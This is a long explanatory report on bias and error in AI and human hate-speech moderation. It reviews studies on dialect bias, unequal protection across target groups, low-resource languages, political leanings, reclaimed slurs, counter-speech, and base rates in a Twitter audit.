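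A language model that moderates from a written policy can also pick up prejudice from the vast amount of other text it has learned from. If news stories and novels in that text mostly use "he be working" in the speech of criminals or uneducated characters, the model could associate the grammar with those characters even though no passage mentions race.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested for this kind of prejudice in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They gave language models texts in African American English and in standard English, and asked what the writers were like. The models associated the dialect with worse traits and less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to recommend convicting its speakers of crimes. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the answers were much more positive, so a developer who checked only for openly racist answers would have missed the problem.

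The next stage of training may not fix this bias. Developers often use a reward model, which scores answers so that the language model learns to produce the ones people prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models were about 4 per cent less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American English. The models also often scored these texts below equivalent texts in mainstream English.

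These experiments did not involve moderation, so they suggest a possible source of bias but don't show how many posts it affects. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested a toxicity classifier, toxic-bert, which on average scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high as text in standard English. For "identity hate", the closest category to hate speech, the ratio was 8.8. But a ratio that large can come from very low scores, and a rise from 0.001 to 0.0088, for example, would not get a post removed. Toxic-bert is also a much older kind of system than the models that platforms now prompt with a policy.

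### The same sentence about seven groups

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models for unequal treatment of target groups. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, 325 hateful and 96 harmless. Each template had a version for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Only the group changed between versions, so no group had harder sentences than another.

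They ran the tests in September 2026. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on HateCheck as a whole. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences a model catches and the share of harmless ones it leaves alone.

Wang and Song then calculated an excess error for each group:

Δ<sub>g</sub> = (1/|T|) Σ<sub>t</sub> ( e<sub>tg</sub> − (1/6) Σ<sub>h≠g</sub> e<sub>th</sub> )

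Here *T* is the set of templates, and e<sub>tg</sub> is 1 if the model gets template *t* wrong for group *g* and 0 if it gets it right. The second term is the average error for the other six groups on the same template. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women. If it also misses the version about immigrants, the template adds 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. If it misses every version, the template adds 0, because the sentence is hard for the model whichever group it names. The formula then averages the results over all the templates.

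| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 |

Hy4 would get the same result if it missed only the version about women in 27 of the 325 hateful templates. MiniMax's excess is small enough to be due to chance. Hy4 also missed more hate against immigrants, by 2.9 points, but none of the four models clearly missed more hate against any other group.

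A model's overall accuracy did not show how large its gap was. DeepSeek had the highest balanced accuracy and the second-largest gap, while MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy and almost no gap. Closing Hy4's gap would raise its overall recall on these templates by only about 1.2 points, and its balanced accuracy by about 0.006, because women are one of seven groups.

The models also had to give a short reason for each verdict. Hy4 described "I have so much disdain for these women" as "strong personal dislike" and did not label it hate speech. It labelled the same sentence about trans people hate speech, with the reason that it showed disdain for them "as a group". To count how often this contrast occurred, Wang and Song searched the reasons automatically for phrases that denied an attack on a group or described the hostility as personal. The contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates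 where Hy4 missed the version about women but caught versions about other groups, in 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and in 4 of 6 for GLM.

The models' stated reasons are consistent enough to suggest that the models required more evidence to classify hostility to women as group hatred. These reasons may not have caused the verdicts, and Wang and Song do not assume that they did.

Some of these distinctions are defensible. "That woman" is the ordinary way to refer to a particular person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person being trans. A reader might reasonably see a threat to murder "that woman" as a threat to an individual and the same threat to "that trans person" as hatred of a group, although HateCheck labels both as hateful. But not all the errors can be defended this way, since Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

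Wang and Song next added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt. It lists sex as a protected characteristic, so it should have helped if the only problem was uncertainty about whether women counted as a protected group. Hy4's excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition may have helped a little, but it did not solve the problem. DeepSeek's answer was now that the threat to murder "that woman" did not target her for belonging to a protected group, and it still labelled the other six versions hate speech.

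The definition had a stronger effect where it left a group out. It does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, on the ground that the definition did not list immigrants. A platform that adds a definition to its prompt may protect the groups it omits less well, without protecting the listed groups much better.

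The result about women may not hold more widely, because all four models came from Chinese companies and the sentences were short, artificial and in English. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found a similar weakness when they tested eight open models on existing hate-speech data. The average AUC was 0.57 for posts about women, the lowest of ten groups, and 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people. The posts differed in more than their target, so those about some groups may have been harder to classify. Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services were most accurate on posts about women, so the gap seems to depend on the model.

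### When the test creates the bias

Wang and Song's models also appeared to over-flag sentences about some groups, but this may be because the full HateCheck does not contain the same sentences for every group. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of the harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6 per cent of those about any other group. HateCheck has 81 templates for reclaimed slurs, which models are especially likely to misclassify, and only some groups have them.

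The comparison was unfair to the models because some groups' test sets contained harder sentences. Eight of GLM's 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. On the 96 harmless templates that all seven groups shared, its excess false-positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points, with a margin of error that reached almost to zero. Most of the other apparent disparities in false positives disappeared.

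This weakens the evidence that these models react to the name of a group alone, as the classifier in Dixon and colleagues' study did. But it doesn't show that they treat speakers equally, because people who use reclaimed slurs still have their posts removed. The bias would be against a way of speaking rather than a topic, and a test that gives every group the same sentences leaves out differences in how people speak.

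### Languages with little data

A model trained on too few posts in a language can both flag harmless posts and miss hateful ones. Suppose a model learns from 50,000 labelled posts in English and 200 in another language. If that language's word for "cockroach" appears only twice, both times as an insult, the model might flag an advertisement for pest control. If the usual local insult compares a group to some other animal, that insult may not appear in the 200 posts at all, and the model will let it through.

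The best-known case is Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew posts during the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. A 2022 review by BSR, a consultancy that Meta had hired, found that wrongful removals were more common in Arabic, while Meta more often failed to act on rule-breaking posts in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. It had also sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the Palestinian dialect. BSR found no intention to discriminate, but the errors silenced Arabic speakers and left people exposed to abuse in Hebrew.

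Newer models officially support far more languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in 11 languages. The tests used hateful sentences without slurs or swearing, and harmless sentences that resembled hate speech, such as denials of hateful claims. Two of the three authors work for a company that builds safety software, although the paper does not test that company's products.

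Better models helped in most of the languages, but not in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters. PolyGuard, a moderation model trained on all 11 languages, had an AUC of 0.87 in English, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in the romanised Hindi (0.5 is chance). People could judge these sentences, since native speakers who labelled them reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

PolyGuard flagged 69 per cent of the harmless Arabic sentences, the highest rate for any language tested. It also missed 16 per cent of the hateful Arabic sentences, compared with under 1 per cent of the hateful English ones. Its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, so a platform's own system may have different error rates. The test sentences were also deliberately difficult. But neither of these facts easily explains the gap between languages, because the same model was given similar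 tests in all of them.

False alarms are not consistently more or less common in English than in other languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models by asking them to rewrite hateful texts politely, a harmless task that they sometimes refused. The models refused more often in English than in the multilingual datasets, and particularly when the text attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology.

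### Why correcting one bias can worsen the other

The easiest way to stop a model from flagging harmless Arabic posts is to make it less sensitive to Arabic. But it will then miss more hate in Arabic, much of which Arabic speakers read. Sabadin and colleagues' results for two versions of Qwen3Guard, another moderation model, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, illustrate this risk.

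| Language | Harmless flagged, small | Harmless flagged, large | Hate missed, small | Hate missed, large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 41.3% | 26.2% | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Arabic | 43.4% | 28.7% | 49.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi (romanised) | 22.7% | 19.9% | 72.1% | 77.1% |

In English, the larger model was better at telling hate from harmless speech, so false positives and false negatives both fell. In Arabic, it mostly just flagged less. An auditor who looked only at false positives would miss this difference, because they fell by about as much in both languages. Romanised Hindi has the lowest false-positive rate of the three because the models rarely flag it.

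Identity words create the same difficulty. Sabadin and colleagues also tested a simple word list, and most of the veiled hate it caught contained words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false alarms. Deleting those words would stop the list from flagging people who describe themselves, but the list would also miss more of the abuse aimed at them. Lengthening the list raised the share of harmless English sentences flagged from 53 to 70 per cent and cut the share of hateful ones missed from 61 to 46 per cent.

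The conflict can be avoided, as the English results for Qwen3Guard show. A model that understands a dialect or language better can make fewer errors of both kinds. But a company under pressure over one kind of error may only change a threshold or a word list, which does not improve the model's understanding.

Choosing different annotators also shifts protection from one group to another. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used 16,221 Americans' judgements of about 102,000 comments to simulate moderation by different pools of people. Women wanted to remove 33 per cent of comments and men 30 per cent, after adjusting for other differences. Black respondents wanted to remove 35 per cent and Asian respondents 39 per cent. When men made up 10 per cent of the pool, moderation removed 22.5 per cent of the toxicity women perceived; when men made up 90 per cent, it removed 12 per cent.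 Lesbian, gay and bisexual people got less protection than others until they made up about 40 per cent of the pool, far more than their share of the population.

A representative pool would therefore not protect everyone equally. But Chen and Lee count only the toxicity that moderation removes. By that measure, a pool that deleted every comment would protect everyone perfectly, so the simulation cannot show how much the extra protection would restrict speakers.

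### Do models favour one political side?

Conservatives often suspect that moderation models share the politics of the people who build them. Many studies have found that language models lean left when they answer political questions, according to *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025). *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compared language models' writing with speeches in the US Congress and found that the models used more terms typical of Democrats than of Republicans.

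A model that leans left on a questionnaire may still moderate evenly. The larger models tested by Debevc and colleagues also leaned left and libertarian. Telling them to adopt other political identities could move a model's economic position almost from one end of the scale to the other, but it changed the estimated probability that a post was hateful much less. The standard deviation due to these identities was at most 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. That could change the decision on a borderline post, but it would not make a model treat clear hate speech as harmless.

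The politics of the character a model is told to play affects its judgments more when the target is a political group. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) had models play detailed left-wing and right-wing characters and judge attacks on political groups. The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, labelled the following shares of those attacks hateful.

| Target of the attack | Playing a left-wing character | Playing a right-wing character |
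| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |

When the model played a left-wing or right-wing character, it was more likely to flag attacks on that character's own side as hateful. A smaller Llama model instead flagged more attacks on every group, including conservatives, when it played a left-wing character. Because the characters were deliberately extreme, the experiment shows that a prompt can bias a model in either direction, but not that models are biased by default.

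Evidence about the default is more limited. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado reported that OpenAI's moderation service flagged hostile comments about liberals more often than the same comments about conservatives. OpenAI has since replaced the model behind the service. Civelli and colleagues also cite work by Shangbin Feng and others, who found that models pick up political leanings from their training text and that these leanings affect abuse against which groups the models detect.

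Removals could also fall more heavily on one side even if the model were unbiased. Meta's rules protect people from attacks based on religion or gender identity, but not on party membership. If people on the right write more posts that attack Muslims or trans people, a model that applied those rules perfectly would remove more posts from the right. Conservatives could still object to the choice of protected groups, but that is a complaint about the policy. To show that the model is biased, they would need to find that it makes more mistakes on right-wing posts than on left-wing ones under the same rule. None of these experiments measured that on a real platform.

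## Why do systems misread reclaimed slurs, quotation and counter-speech?

A post can contain a hateful expression without being hateful. The writer may be quoting, arguing with or mocking a bigot. Or they may belong to the group that a slur demeans and be using the word with affection. When software removes such posts, it often silences the people the rules are meant to protect.

### Using words and mentioning them

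Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to hate speech. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" is using the phrase, while someone who replies that "the charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" is mentioning it to reject it. The reply is counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate speech and often has to repeat it. The woman who wrote about the man on the train was also mentioning his words.

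Quotation marks can show that a writer is only mentioning a phrase, but people often leave them out online. A detector then has to infer from the rest of the post whether the writer endorses the phrase. Satire makes this harder because the writer pretends to endorse it. In one post collected for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, the writer imitated an online Nazi by stringing slurs together, then condemned people who talk that way. Perspective API scored the post 0.62 higher than the share of LGBTQ annotators who would have reported it if the writer were also LGBTQ.

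A reclaimed slur raises a different problem, because the speaker is using the word rather than quoting it. The philosopher Robin Jeshion describes two kinds of reclamation. In one, the word becomes an acceptable name for the group, as "queer" has. In the other, members use it among themselves as a sign of friendship, but it remains unacceptable from anyone else, as with the n-word. In this second case, the same sentence can be friendly from a member of the group and insulting from an outsider.

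LGBTQ people exchange playful insults, which researchers call "mock impoliteness", as a way of coping with hostility. Drawing on that research, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) warned in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* that software which measures toxicity without recognising how these insults are used could defeat its own purpose. Hartmann and colleagues summarise the results as showing that Perspective systematically over-flagged LGBTQ speech and counter-speech. Later work by Rebecca Dorn found that tweets from less represented gender groups got higher toxicity scores, according to USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024).

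### What the software does not see

A classifier that receives only the text of a post usually lacks three kinds of information:

- **Who is speaking.** The writer's profile, photograph and earlier posts may show whether they belong to the group the slur targets.
- **Who is listening.** A joke among friends can reach strangers who do not know that it is one.
- **What the post is part of.** It may answer an insult, quote a song or caption a picture, and make little sense alone.

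Developers can supply some of this context. MultiPRIDE, a 2026 research competition on reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets, had one track for systems that read only the tweet and another for systems that could also use the author's profile, according to *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026). *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), which describes one of the entries, lists other obstacles: the datasets are small, contain far fewer reclaimed uses than other uses, and come from cultures that reclaim slurs differently. Profiles do not always reveal users' identities, and the IYKYK researchers oppose software that guesses them because it would support surveillance.

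Human moderators make similar mistakes when they lack context. In 2025 the Oversight Board considered a poem from Argentina that a user posted as a series of images. Meta's reviewer saw only one of the images, which the Board said made it "virtually impossible" to tell that the slurs were permissible.

Moderators who know the language can also disagree. In an earlier case about reclaiming Arabic slurs, one moderator left the post up, a second removed it, a third restored it, a fourth removed it again and a fifth upheld the removal. All five spoke fluent Arabic, according to the Oversight Board, which overturned the removal.

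### Tests on quotation and counter-speech

Gligorić and colleagues tested models on hateful statements paired with replies that experts had written to counter them. Asked whether each text used hateful language or only mentioned it, GPT-4 misclassified 20 per cent of the mentions as uses. Asked whether each text was hate speech, it wrongly flagged 8.9 per cent of the replies. Classification by Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the replies.

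Across replies to hate speech and to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of those in which it had confused mention with use, compared with 4.5 per cent of the others. The confusion may have caused the wrong flags, or some replies may have been harder to classify in both tests.

GPT-4 flagged 29 per cent of replies to hate speech that contained quotation marks, compared with 7 per cent of those that did not. The first figure appears to rest on only seven replies, but the gap was similar for misinformation, at 25 and 10 per cent. This may be because people quote word for word when the original is especially harsh, so replies with quotation marks contain more hostile language.

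Better prompts removed most of GPT-4's errors on counter-speech.

| Addition to the prompt | Counter-speech wrongly flagged | Hate speech caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| Explanation of use and mention | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| Worked examples | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| Both, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% |

This is encouraging for policy-as-prompt, since the model lost little recall in exchange. But expert replies are tidier than most online arguments, and Gligorić and colleagues warn that people could disguise harassment as counter-speech to exploit a lenient rule.

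The problem persists in current models. In Wang and Song's tests of September 2026, MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 HateCheck sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it. The errors were spread evenly across target groups. The model's explanations often mentioned the quotation but still gave the derogatory words as the reason for flagging, so it seems to have applied a stricter rule rather than missed the quotation marks. The prompt contained no exemption for quotations. A platform could add one, like the exemption in Meta's policy for people who repeat hate speech to condemn it, but Wang and Song did not test this.

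It is less clear what share of all false positives these errors account for. Hartmann and colleagues examined 928 wrongly flagged texts from two datasets and coded the apparent causes. Counter-speech made up 6 to 9 per cent of the codes for each of the five commercial services, and reclaimed language made up 0 to 10 per cent. Neutral statements that named a group were a more common cause for most of the services. These figures are shares of the mistakes, not the rates at which the services flag such speech, and they depend on how much of it the datasets contain.

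### Disagreement among community members

Researchers often ask members of the targeted group to label reclaimed slurs, assuming that insiders know how to read them. In *IYKYK* ("if you know, you know"), Christina Chance and six colleagues tested whether insiders agree on how to read them. They chose 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (an insult for women). They recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black people, queer people and women working in AI, and each annotator labelled posts containing a slur that targets their own community.

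The annotators judged whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and in what context it appeared. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech if the writer belonged to the community and if they did not.

| Slur | Agreement across questions (alpha) | Agreement on whether reclaimed (alpha) | Gap from Perspective, writer an insider | Gap from Perspective, writer an outsider |
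| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.211 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.15 | 0.096 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | 0.06 | −0.025 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Agreement among annotators was very low within every community, and no better than chance on whether the n-word was reclaimed. They agreed most on whether a use was derogatory, but even there alpha did not exceed 0.33.

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. Two annotators gave opposite labels to one joke because one thought it was about Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Other disagreement came from the choice of posts, which included b-word posts about actual dogs and f-word posts about cigarettes. But interviews with seven of the annotators revealed real differences of opinion. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to gay men.

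The last two columns of the table compare annotators with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. They show the average size of the gap between the share of annotators who would report a post and the score Perspective gave it. If a third of annotators would report a post that Perspective scored at 0.75, the gap would be about 0.42. For the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to what annotators wanted for outsiders than for insiders. It scored every post containing the word at 0.40 or higher, including one that paraphrased the rapper Noname.

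The sample is too small to show what Black people, LGBTQ people or women in general think. Only six to nine people judged each slur, all recruited through professional networks in AI. The researchers do not claim that the results generalise. They also selected posts that another classifier had rated highly toxic or not toxic, and showed annotators only the text. Annotators might agree more if they could see the writer's profile and the surrounding conversation.

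### Eight systems on the same posts

Chance and Chang then gave the 300 posts to four general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's service, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Meta's LlamaGuard 3). They compared each system's verdict, "reclaimed" or "derogatory", with the majority label from the community annotators.

Agreement was poor, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30 across the three slurs. For the n-word, nearly every system did worse than chance, and the best, Llama 3, had a kappa of only 0.04. About 59 per cent of the posts had a majority label of "reclaimed", so a program that always gave that answer would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service beat that figure, and only with a longer prompt that defined the two labels. Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general models.

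WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, but its developers designed it mainly to check requests to chatbots. Chance and Chang had to count posts it classified as harmful requests as "derogatory", although the posts were not requests. They did the same with LlamaGuard's "unsafe" label and ShieldGemma scores above 0.5. Those systems check whether a text breaks a safety rule, not whether a slur is reclaimed. The results show what could happen if a platform used them on social media posts, but not that they fail at their intended tasks.

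The general models were also at a disadvantage. The community annotators assumed that the writer was an insider when they decided whether a slur was reclaimed, but only the longer prompt given to the models included this assumption. Any improvement with that prompt could therefore come from the assumption as well as from the definitions.

The longer prompt raised the F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses in GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's service but lowered it in Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations changed more consistently than their scores. They began to repeat words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", and the prompt's term "reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic words in explanations for *derogatory* verdicts.

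ShieldGemma's improvement shows how a better score can mislead. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to the model's policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation, its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, it fell by 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones. The model had mostly become more lenient, which raised its score because most of the posts were reclaimed uses.

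Several of the models are well behind the current best. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A current model might recognise more song lyrics and in-jokes, but it still could not identify who wrote an ambiguous post unless the platform supplied that information.

### What counts as a mistake when insiders disagree?

Low agreement among insiders is a problem for critics as well as for the software. To say that a system misread a reclaimed slur, a critic needs a correct reading to compare it with, but the majority label may depend on which six people took part.

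The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, and Chance and Chang argue, as one of their main conclusions, that these failures disproportionately burden Black users. But the annotators also agreed most about the b-word and least about the n-word, so the poor results for the n-word could partly reflect unreliable labels rather than systems that are worse at interpreting Black users' language.

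Critics can avoid this difficulty by looking at patterns instead of single posts. People may disagree about which uses of the n-word are acceptable, but few of these disagreements would justify flagging all of them. Perspective's large gap for insiders is evidence of such a pattern. This measure compares scores with the share of people who would report a post, so it doesn't require a correct label, but it does assume that the scores are accurate probabilities.

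Some cases are also clear under the platform's own rule. Meta allows slurs that people use "self-referentially or in an empowering way", so the exception depends on how the speaker uses the word, not on whether every member of the group likes it. Meta removed an Instagram video in which a drag performer called themselves a "faggy martyr", then admitted the error after the Oversight Board raised it, according to Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025). Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five more posts, including one in which a Greek drag queen used a slur for gay men about themselves. In a Brazilian case about a post celebrating lesbians, the Board criticised Meta's "repeated errors" in applying the exception, the news site Gay Sonoma reported. The Board chooses its cases, so they do not show how common such errors are.

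The critics' case is stronger for quotation and counter-speech than for reclaimed slurs. A reply that calls a claim about Jews a medieval stereotype usually contains enough evidence of its purpose, and Gligorić and colleagues used prompts to show that software can use that evidence. For reclaimed slurs, the evidence is often outside the text, but users may be able to supply it through appeals that let them explain themselves.

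Even a full explanation would not settle every case. The Board's decision on the Arabic slurs notes the concern that some audiences may still hear a reclaimed word as a slur, whatever the speaker intends. One interviewee in *IYKYK* wondered whether removing a post to spare one person would be worth the harm to others who use the word.

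## How much permitted speech is removed by mistake?

The researchers who tested software on slurs and counter-speech deliberately chose difficult posts. Their results show what kinds of mistakes the software makes, but not how many it would make on ordinary posts. Nearly all ordinary posts are harmless, so even a low error rate on them can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

### Why most flags can be wrong

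Suppose 290 of 100,000 posts are hateful, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them, or 261 posts. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,710, or about 997. Only 21 per cent of the 1,258 flagged posts are hateful, so a platform that deleted them all would remove nearly four permitted posts for every hateful one.

If *p* is the share of posts that are hateful, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of permitted posts that the detector wrongly flags, then

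precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The same detector would have a precision of 99 per cent on a test set in which half the posts were hateful. To reach even 90 per cent precision on the 100,000 posts, while still catching 261 hateful ones, it would have to cut its false positives from 997 to 29, or about one permitted post in 3,400.

Engineers can also raise the threshold, but then the detector misses more hate speech. The figures below are invented, except for the second row, which repeats the example above.

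| Threshold | Hateful posts caught | Hateful posts missed | Permitted posts flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 276 | 14 | 4,986 | 5% |
| Medium | 261 | 29 | 997 | 21% |
| High | 145 | 145 | 100 | 59% |
| Very high | 58 | 232 | 10 | 85% |

At the highest threshold, only about one flag in seven is wrong, but four-fifths of the hateful posts stay up.

Precision also improves if the detector checks only posts that are more likely to be hateful. If users reported 1,000 posts and 100 of them were hateful, the original detector would flag 90 correctly and 9 wrongly, a precision of 91 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because permitted posts that people report tend to look more like hate speech than the average post does. Still, a platform that switches from scanning every post to checking only reported ones can expect to flag fewer permitted posts by mistake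 with the same software.

### One day on Twitter

The rate of 290 in 100,000 comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. The researchers started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022, collected about ten minutes after posting. They then sampled 540,000 original tweets, with 45,000 for each of eight languages and 45,000 for each of four countries where most tweets were in English.

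Three native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's policy. They agreed only moderately (kappa 0.50). One of the researchers then reviewed every tweet that any of the three had labelled hateful, so the final labels depend partly on one person's reading of the policy.

On average across the eight languages, 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.11 per cent in Portuguese to 0.60 per cent in French. The researchers estimated that people posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in these languages. Someone who read 200 tweets a day in the order they appeared would see a hateful one roughly every two days.

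Five months later, about 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter may not have removed all of the missing 20 per cent, because users can delete their own tweets and the data did not distinguish those deletions from Twitter's removals. Account suspensions, the clearest sign of enforcement, explained the disappearance of only 8.6 per cent of the hateful tweets. Twitter had suspended 8.4 per cent of the users who posted hate and 8.2 per cent of the others.

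Twitter did act against other kinds of content. With other factors held constant, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets and adult content was 17 points more likely, but the difference for hate speech was close to zero. Twitter also did not concentrate on clear cases of hate speech. Among tweets that all three annotators had called hateful, 20 per cent disappeared, compared with 21 per cent of those that only one had.

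The audit is much better evidence about missed hate than about wrongful removal. Many harmless tweets also disappeared, but they cannot all be counted as mistakes, because users may have deleted their own tweets or Twitter may have suspended their accounts for something else. Among suspended accounts whose sampled tweet was neutral, an average of 23 per cent of the other tweets looked like scams, compared with 0.2 per cent for similar accounts that stayed active. Twitter failed to remove most hate, but it could still have wrongly removed a lot of permitted speech.

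### What automatic removal would have done

To find out whether software could have done better, the researchers ran existing classifiers, Perspective API and GPT-5.1 on the labelled tweets. Perspective's score for attacks on identity was the best of the classifiers in all eight languages, but still poor. The researchers measured performance by average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect system would score 1, and one that ranked tweets at random would score about 0.003. Perspective scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish.

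GPT-5.1 also caught a large share of the hate only by flagging far more tweets that were not hateful. Some of these apparent mistakes may come from the prompt, which described hate speech as often including "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group. The annotators had used a narrower standard, looking for direct attacks and incitement, so a model that followed the prompt correctly would still flag some tweets they had labelled as not hateful.

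The rarity of hate also partly explains the earlier result that 38 per cent of the tweets in the top half per cent of scores were offensive but not hateful. If only 0.29 per cent of tweets are hateful, more than 40 per cent of the tweets in the top half per cent will not be hateful, even with a perfect ranking.

The classifiers were more useful for choosing which tweets moderators should review than for deleting tweets automatically. About half of all hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2 per cent. Out of 100,000 tweets, the 3,200 with the highest scores would therefore include about 145 hateful ones. Deleting all 3,200 would remove more than 3,000 tweets that the policy permits. But a moderator who read them would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading tweets at random.

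### The cost of human review

The researchers simulated a system in which software ranked tweets and people made the decisions. It multiplied each tweet's hate score by the logarithm of one plus its early engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes), so that moderators started with tweets that were both likely to be hateful and likely to spread. The number of tweets they could decide in a day was

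*N* = *Mrh* / *k*,

where *M* is the number of moderators, *r* the number of tweets each reads in an hour, *h* the hours each works and *k* the number of people who read each tweet. With 100 tweets an hour, eight hours and three readers per tweet, each additional moderator adds about 267 decisions a day.

They then estimated how much engagement with hate this would prevent. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, adjusted for the share of their work that concerned hate speech, it would have prevented about 25 per cent of that engagement on average across six languages. In Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, it would have prevented almost none. The following table gives the staff and wages needed to do much better in all eight languages, with costs as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

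| Goal | Readers per tweet | Moderators | Cost, all eight languages | Cost, English only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% | 8.2% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% | 2.7% |

Preventing engagement with hateful tweets takes less moderation than removing them all, because few get much engagement. Two-thirds had none in the first ten minutes, and the most popular 11 per cent accounted for 80 per cent of the total.

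The researchers compared these costs with the maximum fines for platforms. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of global turnover, far above the 1.3 per cent cost for English. Preventing 80 per cent of engagement with hate in German would cost about $21 million, less than half the maximum fine under the German law then in force. They conclude that hate speech persists because of platforms' spending choices rather than technical limits. But their cost estimates include only wages, from $4.53 an hour for Arabic to $20 for English, and leave out training, management and equipment. A company deciding what to spend would also consider the fine it expected to pay, which may be much lower than the maximum.

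A more serious limitation for anyone worried about wrongful removal is that the simulation assumes reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read and does not count the permitted tweets they remove by mistake. Of the 3,200 tweets on the list, 3,055 would be permitted. If reviewers wrongly removed 1 per cent of these, they would make about 31 mistakes while removing 145 hateful tweets. At 5 per cent, they would make about 153 mistakes, more than the number of hateful tweets removed.

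A 5 per cent error rate is plausible, because the software would send reviewers the tweets that most resembled hate speech. Assigning three reviewers to each tweet should lower the rate. Human review would very probably still produce far fewer wrongful removals than deleting the whole list, but the simulation cannot estimate how many.

### What has changed since 2022

The tweets date from just before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The researchers attribute most of the enforcement they measured to the previous management, because its moderation team stayed for about a month and platforms usually act soon after a post appears. Under Musk, the company then cut moderation staff and relaxed enforcement, so the study cannot show how much hate X (formerly Twitter) removes today. It also covers only the text of tweets from a single day, not images or video.

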